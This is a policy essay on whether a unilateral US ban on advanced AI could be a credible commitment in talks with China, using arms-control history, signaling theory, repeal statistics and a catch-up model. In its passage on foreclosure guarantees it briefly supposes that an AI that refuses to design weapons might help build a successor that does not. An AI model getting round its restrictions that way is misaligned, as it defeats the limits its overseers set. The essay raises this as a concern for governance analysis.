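Gorbachev later compared the American missiles to a pistol held to his country's head, a clear acknowledgment that they gave the United States leverage. He also thought his predecessors had been foolish to deploy the SS-20. The political scientist Thomas Risse-Kappen argued in 1991 that Western strength alone could not explain the treaty, because earlier Soviet leaders had faced the same missiles and walked out of the talks. Both accounts could be right if the American missiles gave Gorbachev a problem and he was the first leader willing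 to solve it by giving up more missiles than the United States did.

The build-up also risked war. In November 1983, when relations were at their worst in 20 years, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons alarmed at least some Soviet officials, who put forces on higher alert. Historians still disagree about how close this came to war. The build-up may have been less wise than the later treaty makes it seem.

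### What the six cases have in common

The table compares the cases. "Rival" means the other main party to the later talks or, if there were no talks, the party Congress had in mind.

| Case | What the US gave up or threatened | Form and condition | What the rival did | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear tests, 1992** | Further tests, after 1,054 | Law; ended if any foreign state tested | Russia stayed stopped; France resumed for a time; China carried on until 1996 | Signed 1996, not in force |
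| **Anti-satellite tests, 1985** | Shots at objects in space | Spending law; lapsed if the Soviet Union tested | Had stopped in 1982 and did not resume | None |
| **Binary chemical weapons, 1970s–1985** | A new generation of weapons | Refusal of funds; no Soviet condition | Kept producing until about 1987, after Congress reversed itself | US–Soviet agreement 1990, not in force; global convention 1993 |
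| **Biological weapons, 1969** | The whole arsenal | Presidential decision; unconditional | Signed, then secretly expanded | 1972 |
| **CFC sprays, 1978** | About half of American CFC use | Regulation; unconditional | Made smaller cuts and gained market share | 1987 |
| **Missiles in Europe, 1979** | 572 new missiles | NATO decision; depended on talks | Deployed more, then agreed to scrap them all | 1987 |

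A supporter of an AI ban can point out that American restraint on nuclear tests, biological weapons and CFCs was followed by a treaty in each case. A critic can answer that the Soviet Union cheated on the biological weapons treaty, that the Europeans held out for nine years on CFCs, and that Moscow gave up chemical weapons production and the SS-20 missile only after the West had decided to build weapons of its own. Someone who prefers a conditional ban can cite the anti-satellite law, since the United States and the Soviet Union both held back while it was in force, and will treat the 1992 law as a lesson in how to draft such a ban.

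Six cases are too few to decide between them. These cases are well known partly because most of them led to something, and a halt that a rival ignored, like Gorbachev's in 1985, gets less attention. They are also not fully independent. Three of the outcomes depend heavily on Gorbachev, an unusual leader who ended Soviet chemical weapons production, signed the missile treaty and began the halt in nuclear tests that Congress answered in 1992.

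The five cases do count against the stronger claims on each side. American restraint didn't make a treaty impossible, even when it was unconditional. But there is no good evidence in any of the cases that a rival gave up something it badly wanted because the United States had gone first. Russia's halt in nuclear tests comes closest, but it began a year before the American law. Restraint seems to have worked best by exposing the countries that carried on to pressure from others, as Ledogar described. To apply that pressure, the other countries needed something to withhold, such as their votes on the non-proliferation treaty, and it isn't obvious what they could withhold from China over AI.

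In every case of restraint, the United States also gave up something that was worth fairly little to it. The tests had few remaining uses, Nixon had nuclear weapons to fall back on, and consumers were already abandoning the sprays. An American halt on the way to superintelligence would be a far larger sacrifice, so it might impress China more, or tempt it more to take advantage. We can't tell from these cases which it would do.

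AI also differs from most of these technologies in ways that make restraint riskier. Arms negotiators mostly dealt with weapons that both sides had already built and understood. A country that stopped testing nuclear weapons kept its arsenal, so a rival that continued testing for a few years could not disarm it. A country that halted AI development before anyone had built a superintelligence would have no comparable arsenal to fall back on if its rival built one first.

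The older technologies also developed slowly. Four years passed between the American test law and the treaty, and eight between NATO's decision and the missile treaty. China could test throughout those four years without overturning the nuclear balance. If Chinese AI companies are only months behind, an American government that halted could not wait four years to see whether talks succeeded.

Weapons and tests were also easier to count than AI systems are. When China tested a nuclear weapon in October 1993, VERTIC, a small research group in London, identified the explosion from seismic data and commercial satellite images and published the details within hours, according to UNIDIR's history. Beijing first called it an earthquake, then admitted the test the next day. Inspectors could watch the SS-20s being cut up. A training run produces no seismic signal, and a data centre building a forbidden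 system can look the same from above as one running a shopping site. Biological weapons are the closest match among the six cases, because a laboratory that makes them can look much like one that makes vaccines. The rival in that case signed the treaty and cheated on the largest scale of the six.

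## How firmly a domestic law binds a government

Soviet scientists refused to believe that Nixon had closed the American biological weapons programme, although he had. Chinese leaders could doubt an American AI ban just as easily. They would have little reason to change their plans unless they expected the ban to last and Americans to obey it.

Schelling's test is whether those bound by a commitment would lose more than they gain by breaking it. In the house sale, the buyer needed a forfeit larger than the $4,000 he could gain by giving in. A ban with long prison terms easily passes the test for most people who work at AI companies. It is harder to say what the government would forfeit, because Congress can abolish the penalties whenever it has the votes. The house buyer made his bet with someone who wanted to collect, whereas the government's commitment would depend on future Congresses,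 which might prefer to drop it.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can get other governments to believe them. Leaders **tie their hands** by arranging to suffer later if they don't follow through, for example by making a public promise that voters will punish them for breaking. They **sink costs** by spending money upfront that they can't get back whatever they do next, for example on mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this also makes war more likely.

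A ban would partly sink costs and partly tie the government's hands. The research that American companies gave up in the first year would be a sunk cost, because repealing the ban in the second year wouldn't recover it. This loss might show China how seriously Congress took the danger, but it wouldn't give a later Congress any reason to keep the ban. Only the penalties, the work of passing a repeal and the embarrassment of a public reversal would do that, by tying its hands.

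### A promise not to use powerful AI

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies this theory to a different promise. It asks how the United States, if it might get AI powerful enough to overwhelm any other country, could convince its rivals beforehand that it would not use the AI to threaten their survival. A rival that was not convinced might attack first out of fear. The paper sets aside the option of not building superintelligence at all, so its conclusions need some adjustment to apply to a ban.

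They use four kinds of costly signal, which differ in when a country pays and whether its later behaviour changes the bill.

| | Pays now | Pays later |
|---|---|---|
| **Whatever it does next** | Sunk cost, such as mobilising troops | Installment cost, such as maintaining a foreign base |
| **Depending on what it does next** | Reducible cost, such as a deposit it gets back for keeping its word | Tied hands, such as a public promise |

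In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek tested all four mechanisms in experiments. Each could make a signal more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs also worked when the cost was low. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep a large number of AI chips as a deposit in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise.

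Patell and Guest think sunk costs would fail to make the promise they study credible. Suppose that the United States would lose 10 points in a preventive war. A peaceful American government would give up as many as 10 points to avoid the war. An aggressive government that expected to gain another 50 by dominating its rival would give up as many as 60. The aggressive government would therefore be willing to send any signal that a peaceful one would, so the rival learns nothing from the signal.

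Tying a government's hands can work, but in their model an aggressive government keeps its promise only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from domination. This is Schelling's test, and two problems make it hard to pass. In the **power shift** problem, a penalty that looks large today becomes trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. Other governments could threaten to stop trading with that country, but it might no longer need their trade. Voters may not enforce the promise either, because it is unclear whether Americans would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if they benefited.

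In the **type shift** problem, a country's intentions change because new leaders take office or the same leaders grow more aggressive as domination comes within reach. If the rival would lose 10 from a war and 40 from being dominated, the model implies that the rival will hold off attacking only while it thinks the chance of such a change is 25% or less.

The power shift problem is less severe for a promise not to build. A country would break this promise before it had a superintelligence, while it still needed its trading partners and could still lose a war. Building one would also take time, so other countries might notice and respond. But if the country finished in secret, it could ignore the penalties.

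A halt is also harder to fake than a promise of restraint. An aggressive government can promise not to use its AI and keep building it, but under a real ban it has to stop pursuing the AI it wants. A rival would therefore learn more from the sunk costs of a ban than from those in Patell and Guest's model, as long as it could see that the work had stopped.

The type shift problem applies here almost unchanged. Americans elect a new House every two years and a president every four, and the winners may want to race. However, China might tolerate more doubt about a ban than the frightened rival in the model can. With the payoffs in table B, China would do better to halt even if it saw a 40% chance that the United States would resume.

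Patell and Guest also consider **foreclosure guarantees**, which remove an option instead of making it less attractive. The United States might, for example, build only AI systems that could not design new weapons, or that would refuse to. They warn that developers can't yet make AI refuse reliably, that ordinary scientific research can also lead to weapons, and that a system that refuses might help build a successor that doesn't.

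A ban avoids these difficulties, since nobody has to prove how a superintelligence would behave if there isn't one. But the rival would still need to be sure the United States had no hidden system. Patell and Guest say this might mean tracking large amounts of computing power inside the country.

### Seven ways for a ban to fail

A statute can stop working without anyone repealing it, and some failures would be much easier for Beijing to see than others.

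| How the ban fails | Precedent | What Beijing would see |
|---|---|---|
| **Repeal** | Congress ended a ban on nuclear weapons research in 2003 | Months of public debate |
| **Waiver** | A 1995 law required the US embassy in Israel to move to Jerusalem, and presidents waived it every six months for almost 20 years | The waiver, if the law requires the president to publish it |
| **Lapse** | The ban on assault weapons expired in 2004 | The expiry date, years ahead |
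| **Weak enforcement** | President Trump did not enforce the 2024 law against TikTok | Few prosecutions, which could also mean that companies were obeying |
| **Narrow definition** | The Obama administration argued that its 2011 air strikes on Libya were not "hostilities" under the law that limits them to 60 days | New models, with assurances that the ban does not cover them |
| **Military exemption** | The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes | The exemption, but not the work done under it |
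| **Secret work** | The Pentagon can limit reports on its most secret programmes to a handful of legislators | Nothing, unless someone leaked it or spies found it |

The TikTok case is an awkward precedent for talks with China because it showed Chinese officials that a president can set a statute aside while he negotiates with them. Large majorities of both parties voted to ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously in January 2025. Days later, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he kept extending the order until a deal to transfer the American business closed a year later.

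Courts could also block an AI ban. Karsteter (2025) explains in the University of Cincinnati Law Review that a ruling against a law stops its enforcement but does not repeal it, and that legislatures often leave the unenforceable text in place. China therefore could not tell from the US Code alone whether a ban was still enforceable.

A military exemption would matter less if the armed forces depended on the companies the ban stopped. Patell and Guest note that the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI up to $200 million each in 2025. They also cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. Those writers would probably see a halt at the companies as a real loss to the Pentagon, but they would also quickly suspect that the work had moved to a government laboratory.

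If China had halted its own work in response to an American ban, it would lose little from a repeal as long as it saw the repeal coming and could restart in time. It would lose far more if the United States resumed in secret. A ban that Congress might repeal could therefore reassure Beijing more than a supposedly permanent one, if only the first let Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

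### How long American laws last

Repeal is the easiest of these failures to study. The political scientist Jordan Ragusa recorded when later Congresses repealed any part of the landmark laws that Congress passed between 1951 and 2006. According to his summary in LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”* (2010), the risk of repeal rises for about ten years and then falls, and divided government lowers that risk by about 25%.

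The study makes laws look more fragile than they are, because repealing a single provision counts as a repeal. In 2010 Ragusa estimated a 52% chance that the next Congress would repeal some part of President Obama's new health care law if Republicans won only the House. They did, and that Congress repealed several parts of the law, including a tax-reporting rule and a long-term care insurance programme, but most of it survived. Ragusa describes in *Undoing Past Policies* how Republicans failed to repeal the law in 2017, when they controlled both Congress and the presidency, and instead cut the penalty for going without insurance to $0.

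A Congress that disliked an AI ban could weaken it in the same way, by cutting the penalties or raising the limit on the computing power a company may use. Details set by a new department would be even easier to change. The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026) reports that in 2025 Congress and Trump cancelled a record 22 agency actions from the Biden years, using a law that gives such votes a fast track through the Senate.

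Outright repeal is rare partly because the people who benefit from a law organise to defend it. Ragusa found that bills to repeal a law were less likely to pass than bills to create, amend, fund or renew one. Unusually, though, the costs of an AI ban would fall on a few very rich companies and their investors, while its main benefit, a lower risk of catastrophe, would be spread over everyone. The best-organised groups would probably lobby for repeal, so the ban might be less durable than the average landmark law.

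*Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws* (Ragusa and Birkhead, 2015) examines major repeals from 1877 to 2012. Repeals were most common when a united party took power after a long time in the minority. Congress also often repealed wartime laws soon after the war ended. If Congress banned advanced AI in alarm after an AI disaster, it might likewise repeal the ban once people felt safer.

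Evidence from referendums suggests that laws last longer than people might expect. *How long do policy changes matter*, a summary of research on close votes, reports that just under 80% of measures that barely passed were in place 100 years later. Just under 40% of those that barely failed were also in place by then, because voters or legislators adopted them later.

A ban doesn't need to last 100 years to affect talks with China. If each two-year Congress had a 10% chance of ending it, the ban would have a 59% chance of surviving ten years, which is above the one-half that China needs to halt in table B. If the chance of ending it were 20% per Congress, its chance of surviving ten years would be 33%, which is too low for table B but well above the one in nine that China needs on Katzke and Futerman's payoffs. In table A, China would not halt even if the ban were certain to last.

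### The ban on small nuclear weapons

Congress has previously banned research that might lead to a new weapon. In 1993, an amendment by Representatives John Spratt and Elizabeth Furse made it American policy not to conduct research and development "which could lead to the production" of new nuclear weapons with a yield below five kilotons, about a third of the Hiroshima bomb's. The ban did not depend on what other countries did. According to the Congressional Research Service's *New Nuclear Warheads* (2018), a House committee feared that such small weapons would "blur the distinction" between conventional and nuclear war.

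By 2001 the Bush administration wanted to study weapons that could destroy deeply buried bunkers with less fallout. In March 2003 it asked Congress to repeal the ban. Its officials complained of a "chilling effect" on the training of weapons scientists, because nobody could be sure which research might eventually lead to a forbidden weapon.

Kucia reports in *Administration Seeks Repeal of Ban on Nuclear Weapon Research* that a senior official told the House Armed Services Committee the next year's programme didn't require repeal, although later work would. Representative Ellen Tauscher, a California Democrat, objected that the United States would be "talking out of both sides of our mouths" while it tried to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

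Senators Dianne Feinstein and Edward Kennedy tried to keep the ban, but the Senate voted them down, according to the Arms Control Association's *Congress Approves Research on New Nuclear Weapons*. Bush signed the repeal on November 24, 2003, as part of the annual defence bill. Congress kept some control, since weapons designers still needed its permission to go beyond research to engineering, according to the Arms Control Association's *Congress Authorizes New Weapons Research*.

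Congress gave no such permission for a low-yield weapon until 2018, when it also approved money for a submarine-launched warhead, according to the Arms Control Association's *Congress Funds Low-Yield Nuclear Warhead*. The Navy now deploys that warhead, according to the Congressional Research Service. The 1993 ban might not have covered it, because it is a modified version of an existing warhead and outside estimates put its yield at about five kilotons.

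The ban lasted ten years, and Congress repealed it less than nine months after the administration asked. Any foreign government could have followed the whole debate in the newspapers, and would have had many years to react before the United States had a new weapon. AI companies could resume development much faster, particularly if they had kept their chips and staff.

The scientists' complaint is also relevant to AI, because the American bill's ban on traits that "could lead to" superintelligence uses almost the same words as the 1993 amendment. Broad wording makes a ban harder to evade, but it also stops useful work, which gives more people a reason to want it repealed.

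### Pledges that loosened in 2026

Anthropic's safety policy shows how a pledge to stop can weaken as the time to keep it approaches. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, implied that Anthropic would pause development if it could not keep the risk of catastrophe acceptably low. On February 24, 2026, the company replaced the policy with a version without that promise.

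Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards it had promised for more advanced models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, adds that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

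The new policy in effect replaces an unconditional pledge with one that depends on competitors. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it cannot make a strong case that the model is safe, but only when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. It also promises to delay if all its competitors have strong safety measures and its own are worse. In other cases it says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

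Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that a footnote already let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones was about to reach the same danger threshold. But in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an online discussion of the change, a critic says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought the company had broken its commitments. Williams and Freund ended up more favourable, because they prefer an honest account of a company's limits to a promise it won't keep.

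Less than nine months after the change, Anthropic said in a securities filing that, based on the progress it expected, it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Under the current policy, Anthropic responds to this with risk reports, outside review and security projects, and must halt only if one of the conditions about competitors applies.

A statute would be much harder to change than Anthropic's policy. Anthropic's board can approve a new version of the policy after consulting a trust that the company set up, and the company had revised it eight times by July 2026. Breaking the policy also carries no prison sentence. But a future American president could make the same argument about China that Anthropic made about its competitors, and Chinese leaders have now seen that argument persuade a company that had made safety central to its reputation.

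Legislators have loosened AI rules too. The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, and its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Governments and the European Parliament agreed in 2026 to delay these rules until December 2027, and to delay those for AI inside regulated products, such as lifts, from August 2027 to August 2028.

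The EU did not postpone the act's bans on practices such as social scoring, or its rules for general-purpose models, all of which had already begun to apply. A duty is easier to delay before anyone has had to meet it. The American bill would take effect immediately, which gives it some protection against this kind of delay.

### Orders, treaties and demolished equipment

A statute is only one of the forms that an American halt could take.

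| Form | What it takes to undo | Likely time | What the rival can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Executive order** | The president's signature | A day | The text, unless it is secret |
| **Statute** | A vote in both chambers and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto | Months | The text, debates and court cases |
| **Treaty** | Usually a notice of withdrawal | Often three to six months | Whatever its inspectors may visit |
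| **Physical step** | Rebuilding | Months to years | The demolition, but not always the rebuilding |

In the United States, executive orders bind the government least. Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety on his first day back in office. A treaty may be harder to join than a statute is to pass, because two thirds of the Senate must consent, but it may also be easier to leave, because presidents have withdrawn from treaties without a vote in Congress. George W. Bush left the treaty limiting missile defences this way in 2002, and Trump left the 1987 missile treaty in 2019, each after giving six months' notice.

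Treaties have other advantages. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that international institutions can work both as commitments and as costly signals. A treaty can also give the other side inspectors and a right to complain, and some agreements punish violations automatically. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which Patell and Guest cite as a model, a complaint by one participant would bring back UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result, which shows that even an automatic penalty depends on governments being willing to enforce it.

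Physical steps can survive a change of government, but their permanence is easy to exaggerate. In 2008 North Korea blew up the cooling tower of its Yongbyon reactor in front of foreign television crews. Five years later it restarted the reactor with a different cooling system.

Demolishing data centres would delay an American return to the race for longer, because AI chips are expensive and scarce. Deleting a model would be much less convincing, because nobody can prove that no copy exists and researchers would remember what they had learned. Patell and Guest's deposit of chips abroad may be a better compromise, because the United States could keep using them for permitted work. But it would need to deposit a large share of its chips and replace them as they became obsolete.

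### Whether Beijing could make a comparable commitment

Patell and Guest leave open how countries other than the United States could commit themselves. A Chinese ban would be easy to pass but hard to treat as binding, because the Communist Party controls the legislature and the courts. In 2018 the National People's Congress voted 2,958 to 2 to remove the constitution's limit on presidential terms, which allowed Xi Jinping to stay in office beyond two terms. An AI statute would be unlikely to bind him more firmly than the constitution did.

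The type shift problem takes a different form in China. Xi has led the country since 2012 and doesn't face an election that could bring an opponent to power, so a policy he believed in might last longer than an American one. But he could abandon it without a public debate, which would give Washington less warning. The political scientist Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that leaders of one-party states can face consequences for breaking their word, because party elites can remove them. This is less reassuring under Xi, who has so much control over those elites, and outsiders can rarely see what the elites think.

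Beijing could make a halt visible by enforcing it. In 2021 it banned Bitcoin mining, which uses warehouses full of specialised computers. Researchers at Cambridge estimated that China's share of global mining fell from 46% in April to almost nothing in July. By September the estimate was back above 20%, apparently because miners had carried on in secret. The July figure may also have been too low, since it relied on internet addresses that miners could disguise.

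Bitcoin miners have to connect to a public network to earn money, so researchers abroad can at least estimate where they are, but a secret AI project could stay off public networks. To convince the United States that it had halted advanced AI development, China would probably have to let foreign inspectors into its large data centres or put many of its chips under someone else's control. It would have good reason to ask the United States to do the same.

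## What the power to resume does to leverage

A country that has halted its AI development can still threaten to resume, which gives its rival a reason to sign a treaty but also a reason to doubt that the halt will last. If Ann could cancel her contract with the choir for $5, she could threaten to reopen unless Ben closed too. But Ben might hesitate to close, since she could reopen as soon as he did.

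Making a ban easier to reverse strengthens a country's threat to resume development but weakens its assurance that it won't. *Threatening Proliferation* (Volpe 2018) describes the same trade-off among countries that could build nuclear weapons but have not. Such a country has to convince others both that it might build a bomb and that it will hold back if it gets what it wants. Each technical step towards a bomb makes the first claim easier to believe and the second harder. American intelligence noticed in 1975 that several allies had used their ability to build nuclear weapons to press demands on Washington. Japan, for example, bargained for the return of Okinawa.

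Volpe concludes that a country bargains best when it has just become able to enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium, and gains less from each later step. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) reports the same pattern in the nuclear programmes of both American allies and adversaries over six decades. With advanced AI, the United States would reach that intermediate stage by giving up some of an ability it already has. If the comparison holds, its best position might be a halt that it could reverse only slowly and publicly.

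### Undoing the law and restarting the work

A country that has banned its own advanced AI has to lift the ban and find the means to compete before it can rejoin the race. The ban is **legally reversible** if the government can lift it easily, and **physically reversible** if the country still has the chips, staff and lead it had before. A ban can have both properties, only one or neither.

| | Chips, staff and lead remain | Chips, staff or lead are gone |
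|---|---|---|
| **Law is easy to lift** | A short pause with the labs on standby: strong threat, weak reassurance | A pause during which companies sell their chips and lose their researchers: weak threat, some reassurance |
| **Law is hard to lift** | A permanent ban with data centres busy on permitted work: weak threat, and the rival fears secret work | A permanent ban with the data centres demolished: almost no threat, strong reassurance |

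If China's payoffs match table A, the United States needs the threat of resuming and would want to be in the top-left cell. If they match table B, it needs to reassure China and would want to be in the bottom-right cell. A country could end up in the top-right cell by accident if its president can lift the pause in a day but its companies need a year to rebuild.

The bottom left is an awkward place to negotiate from. Washington could not easily threaten to resume, because Congress would first have to repeal the ban, but Beijing would still worry about a secret project in the existing data centres. The American bill would probably start there, because it bans AI systems but leaves the chips in place. It would then move to the right as investors withdrew and researchers found other work.

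A government could slow that drift by paying researchers to stay and keeping idle chips in working order. It cannot preserve its lead this way, because the lead shrinks as long as the rival keeps developing AI.

### Why a six-month lead can last twelve months

Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* estimates how fast the lead would shrink by modeling a leader and a follower that is six months behind. **Catch-up time** is how long the follower needs to reach the level at which the leader halted.

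The follower advances through its own research and by picking up knowledge from the leader, which the paper calls diffusion. There is more to pick up when the gap is wide, so diffusion is fast at first and fades as the follower gets close. The follower then has to cover the last stretch with its own research, which is slow. In the paper's main example this takes 12 months, twice the original lead.

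A simpler version of the model, in which the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, has a formula for this. If *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader halts, then

catch-up time = lead × (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*.

A follower that learns nothing from the leader has a *u* of 0 and needs exactly six months. If diffusion supplies 80% of its progress, *u* is 4, and the formula gives about 12 months.

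Gan inferred how much Chinese companies learn from American ones rather than measuring it. The six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and in the full model, both can be true only if diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. With the same catch-up time, the simpler version gives a share of 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead. The paper's other inputs are also illustrative.

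The example also assumes that the follower's own research is very slow, only as fast as it would be with 1.7% of the leader's computing power and no help from diffusion. That percentage is close to Huawei's chip production relative to that of American companies, but Chinese developers also own and rent Nvidia chips. China's own research is therefore probably faster than the example assumes, which would shorten the catch-up time.

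### A threat that loses value each month

Under a one-sided ban, China could continue developing advanced AI openly while the American lead shrank. In the example of a treaty worth 10 points, the United States gets 5 if it would race after failed talks and 3 if it would not. The table uses the simpler version of Gan's model to show how the American share would change if the value of the American threat to resume fell in proportion to the gap in capability.

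| Months since the American halt | Share of the gap that remains | American share of the 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5.0 |
| 3 | 59% | 4.2 |
| 6 | 31% | 3.6 |
| 9 | 12% | 3.2 |
| 12 | 0% | 3.0 |

The follower copies fastest at the beginning, so half the gap closes in less than four months. China would gain by negotiating slowly. If the real lead is three months, as Sebastian Raschka estimated for public models in December, and diffusion supplies the same share of Chinese progress, everything in the table would happen twice as fast.

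When a one-sided ban expires or comes up for review therefore matters a great deal. If Congress reviewed the ban after two years, the threat to resume would have lost its value long before then. A review after three months would preserve much of that value but leave very little time for talks. Even the biological weapons treaty, which was quick for arms control, opened for signature more than two years after Nixon's announcement.

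A one-sided halt with an early deadline would therefore suit talks that were already close to a deal. The halt would continue past the deadline only if China had met a condition within its reach, such as opening certain data centres to inspectors.

A leader's threat to resume may keep some of its force even after the leader loses its lead. In one of the paper's examples, the two countries agree to pause for 36 months, and the follower cheats from the first day. The leader doesn't resume until the pause ends, by which time the follower has passed it. The leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, less than four months after restarting, because it kept adding computing power during the pause and the follower had nobody to copy once it was ahead.

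This depends on the leader continuing to accumulate chips during the halt. American companies might stop buying chips that they could not use for their main purpose. A temporary Chinese lead could also be decisive if China could use it, for example in a war, before the Americans caught up.

### Why an agreement may run out of time

If both countries halt, the gap between them stays the same, but either might resume in secret. The **response window** is the time a country has to act after the other secretly resumes. For an American government watching China, it equals the time China needs to catch up minus the time American companies need to restart.

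Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips for permitted uses, so that computing power doubles every six months. A secret project that starts later therefore has more chips and catches up faster. The American response window shrinks from 12 months when the agreement begins to 8.6 months after one year and 5.74 months after two. Inspectors who needed ten months to discover a secret project would be in time at the start of the agreement but too late a year into it.

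A shorter window for catching a cheater and resuming makes cheating harder to deter. In the paper's example, each country gets 2.5 if both halt and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but only 1 if the other catches it in time and resumes. A country therefore gains nothing on average by cheating if the chance of being caught in time is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

To keep that chance at 32% as the window shrinks, the countries have to spend more on monitoring. At the start, monitoring costs each country 0.86. Each will pay up to 1.5, its gain from a joint halt compared with a race. The cost reaches that limit 18.9 months into the agreement, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost more than the agreement was worth to either country.

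This date moves a long way when the assumptions change.

| Change to the example | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and can verify it | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 months |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 months |
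| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 months |
| The leader's secret projects also get faster | 12.4 months |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It cannot start |

Shared safety research makes a joint halt safer and therefore more valuable, so each country has less reason to cheat and more reason to pay for monitoring. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until too little of the 36-month pause remains for a cheater to catch up.

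A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months even at the start, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The two countries could still begin an agreement if monitoring cost half as much. The chip controls slow China's own research, so they also give the United States longer to respond if China cheats.

The example assumes that a country would resume after catching the other side cheating. The governments in the example think a race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe. If they put the risk at 80%, as the AI Futures Project's scenario implies, the leader would rather stay halted, and its threat to resume would not be believable. Safety research during the halt gradually makes a race less dangerous, so the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. Cooperation can then last until month 10.4, when the response window becomes too short.

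If the United States alone banned advanced AI but continued its safety research, its threat to resume development could become easier to believe but less valuable as its lead shrank.

### When slowing down raises the risk

A government might slow its companies down rather than race or halt. *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that some rules that do this would make the world less safe if the follower kept racing.

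The paper looks at the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. At full speed this period lasts 18 months, and three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. One rule caps the risk of catastrophe in any month, so it slows the leader mainly near the end. This gives the follower's unregulated AI time to become almost as capable. The cap lowers the risk posed by the leader's own AI from 75% to 65%, but raises the combined risk posed by both countries from 80% to 97%.

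Another rule makes companies use older models for their research, as Dario Amodei's proposed waiting period would. It lowers the leader's own risk to 68% and raises the combined risk to 87%.

Slowing down earlier works better. If the leader halts for the first 12 months and does safety research instead, the combined risk falls to 29%. But this figure holds only if whichever country finishes first somehow ends the danger from the other. If the follower carries on until it finishes too, the risk is 94%, not much better than the 99% from an all-out race.

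### How the United States stayed ready to test

The United States has long experience of keeping the ability to resume what it has stopped. In 1958 it joined Britain and the Soviet Union in an informal halt to nuclear tests. No law required it to continue the halt, and President Eisenhower announced at the end of 1959 that the country was free to resume testing. But when the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, with 45 tests in two months, the United States could quickly resume only underground tests. It was not ready to begin a new series in the atmosphere until April 1962.

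Most of the people who knew how to run atmospheric tests had moved to other jobs, and the new task force had to recall them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Soviet Union had kept its test programme intact. *Genesis of the Readiness Program*, a historical exhibit from Sandia National Laboratories, quotes President Kennedy as saying that the Soviets had prepared to test during negotiations, and that "if they fool us twice, it is our fault".

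In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed to support it on four conditions, known as safeguards (reprinted in Medalia 2009, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*). The United States would continue an aggressive programme of underground tests, maintain laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists, stay able to resume atmospheric tests "promptly", and get better at detecting Soviet violations. Kennedy promised these safeguards in writing, which won over the Republican leader in the Senate, Everett Dirksen. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

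The armed forces and laboratories took the promise seriously for several years. They turned three jets into flying laboratories. Every year from 1964 to 1968, they held full rehearsals over the Pacific in which B-52 bombers dropped dummy weapons full of instruments. Between rehearsals, the crews stayed in practice by studying solar eclipses and the northern lights.

The effort faded once scientists found they could learn most of what they needed from underground tests. The programme lost most of its funding in 1974, President Ford deleted the word "promptly" in 1976, and in 1993 Congress prohibited spending on the ability to test in the atmosphere.

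After the 1992 law halted underground tests too, the Clinton administration wanted the Energy Department to remain able to conduct one within two to three years. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2016) reports that preparing a test would have taken 24 to 36 months in 2002, when the Bush administration planned to shorten that time. But the Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 24 No. 22* later reported that the department had no central test-readiness programme, although it still aimed to be able to test within three years. Scheber (2025) called for urgent work to restore the ability to test within two years, with money held in an "escrow" account until a president needed it.

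Readiness therefore declined even in a country that had a formal policy of maintaining it and spent billions of dollars a year on nuclear weapons. An AI industry would probably lose its readiness much faster, because its researchers could earn large salaries elsewhere and its chips would soon be out of date.

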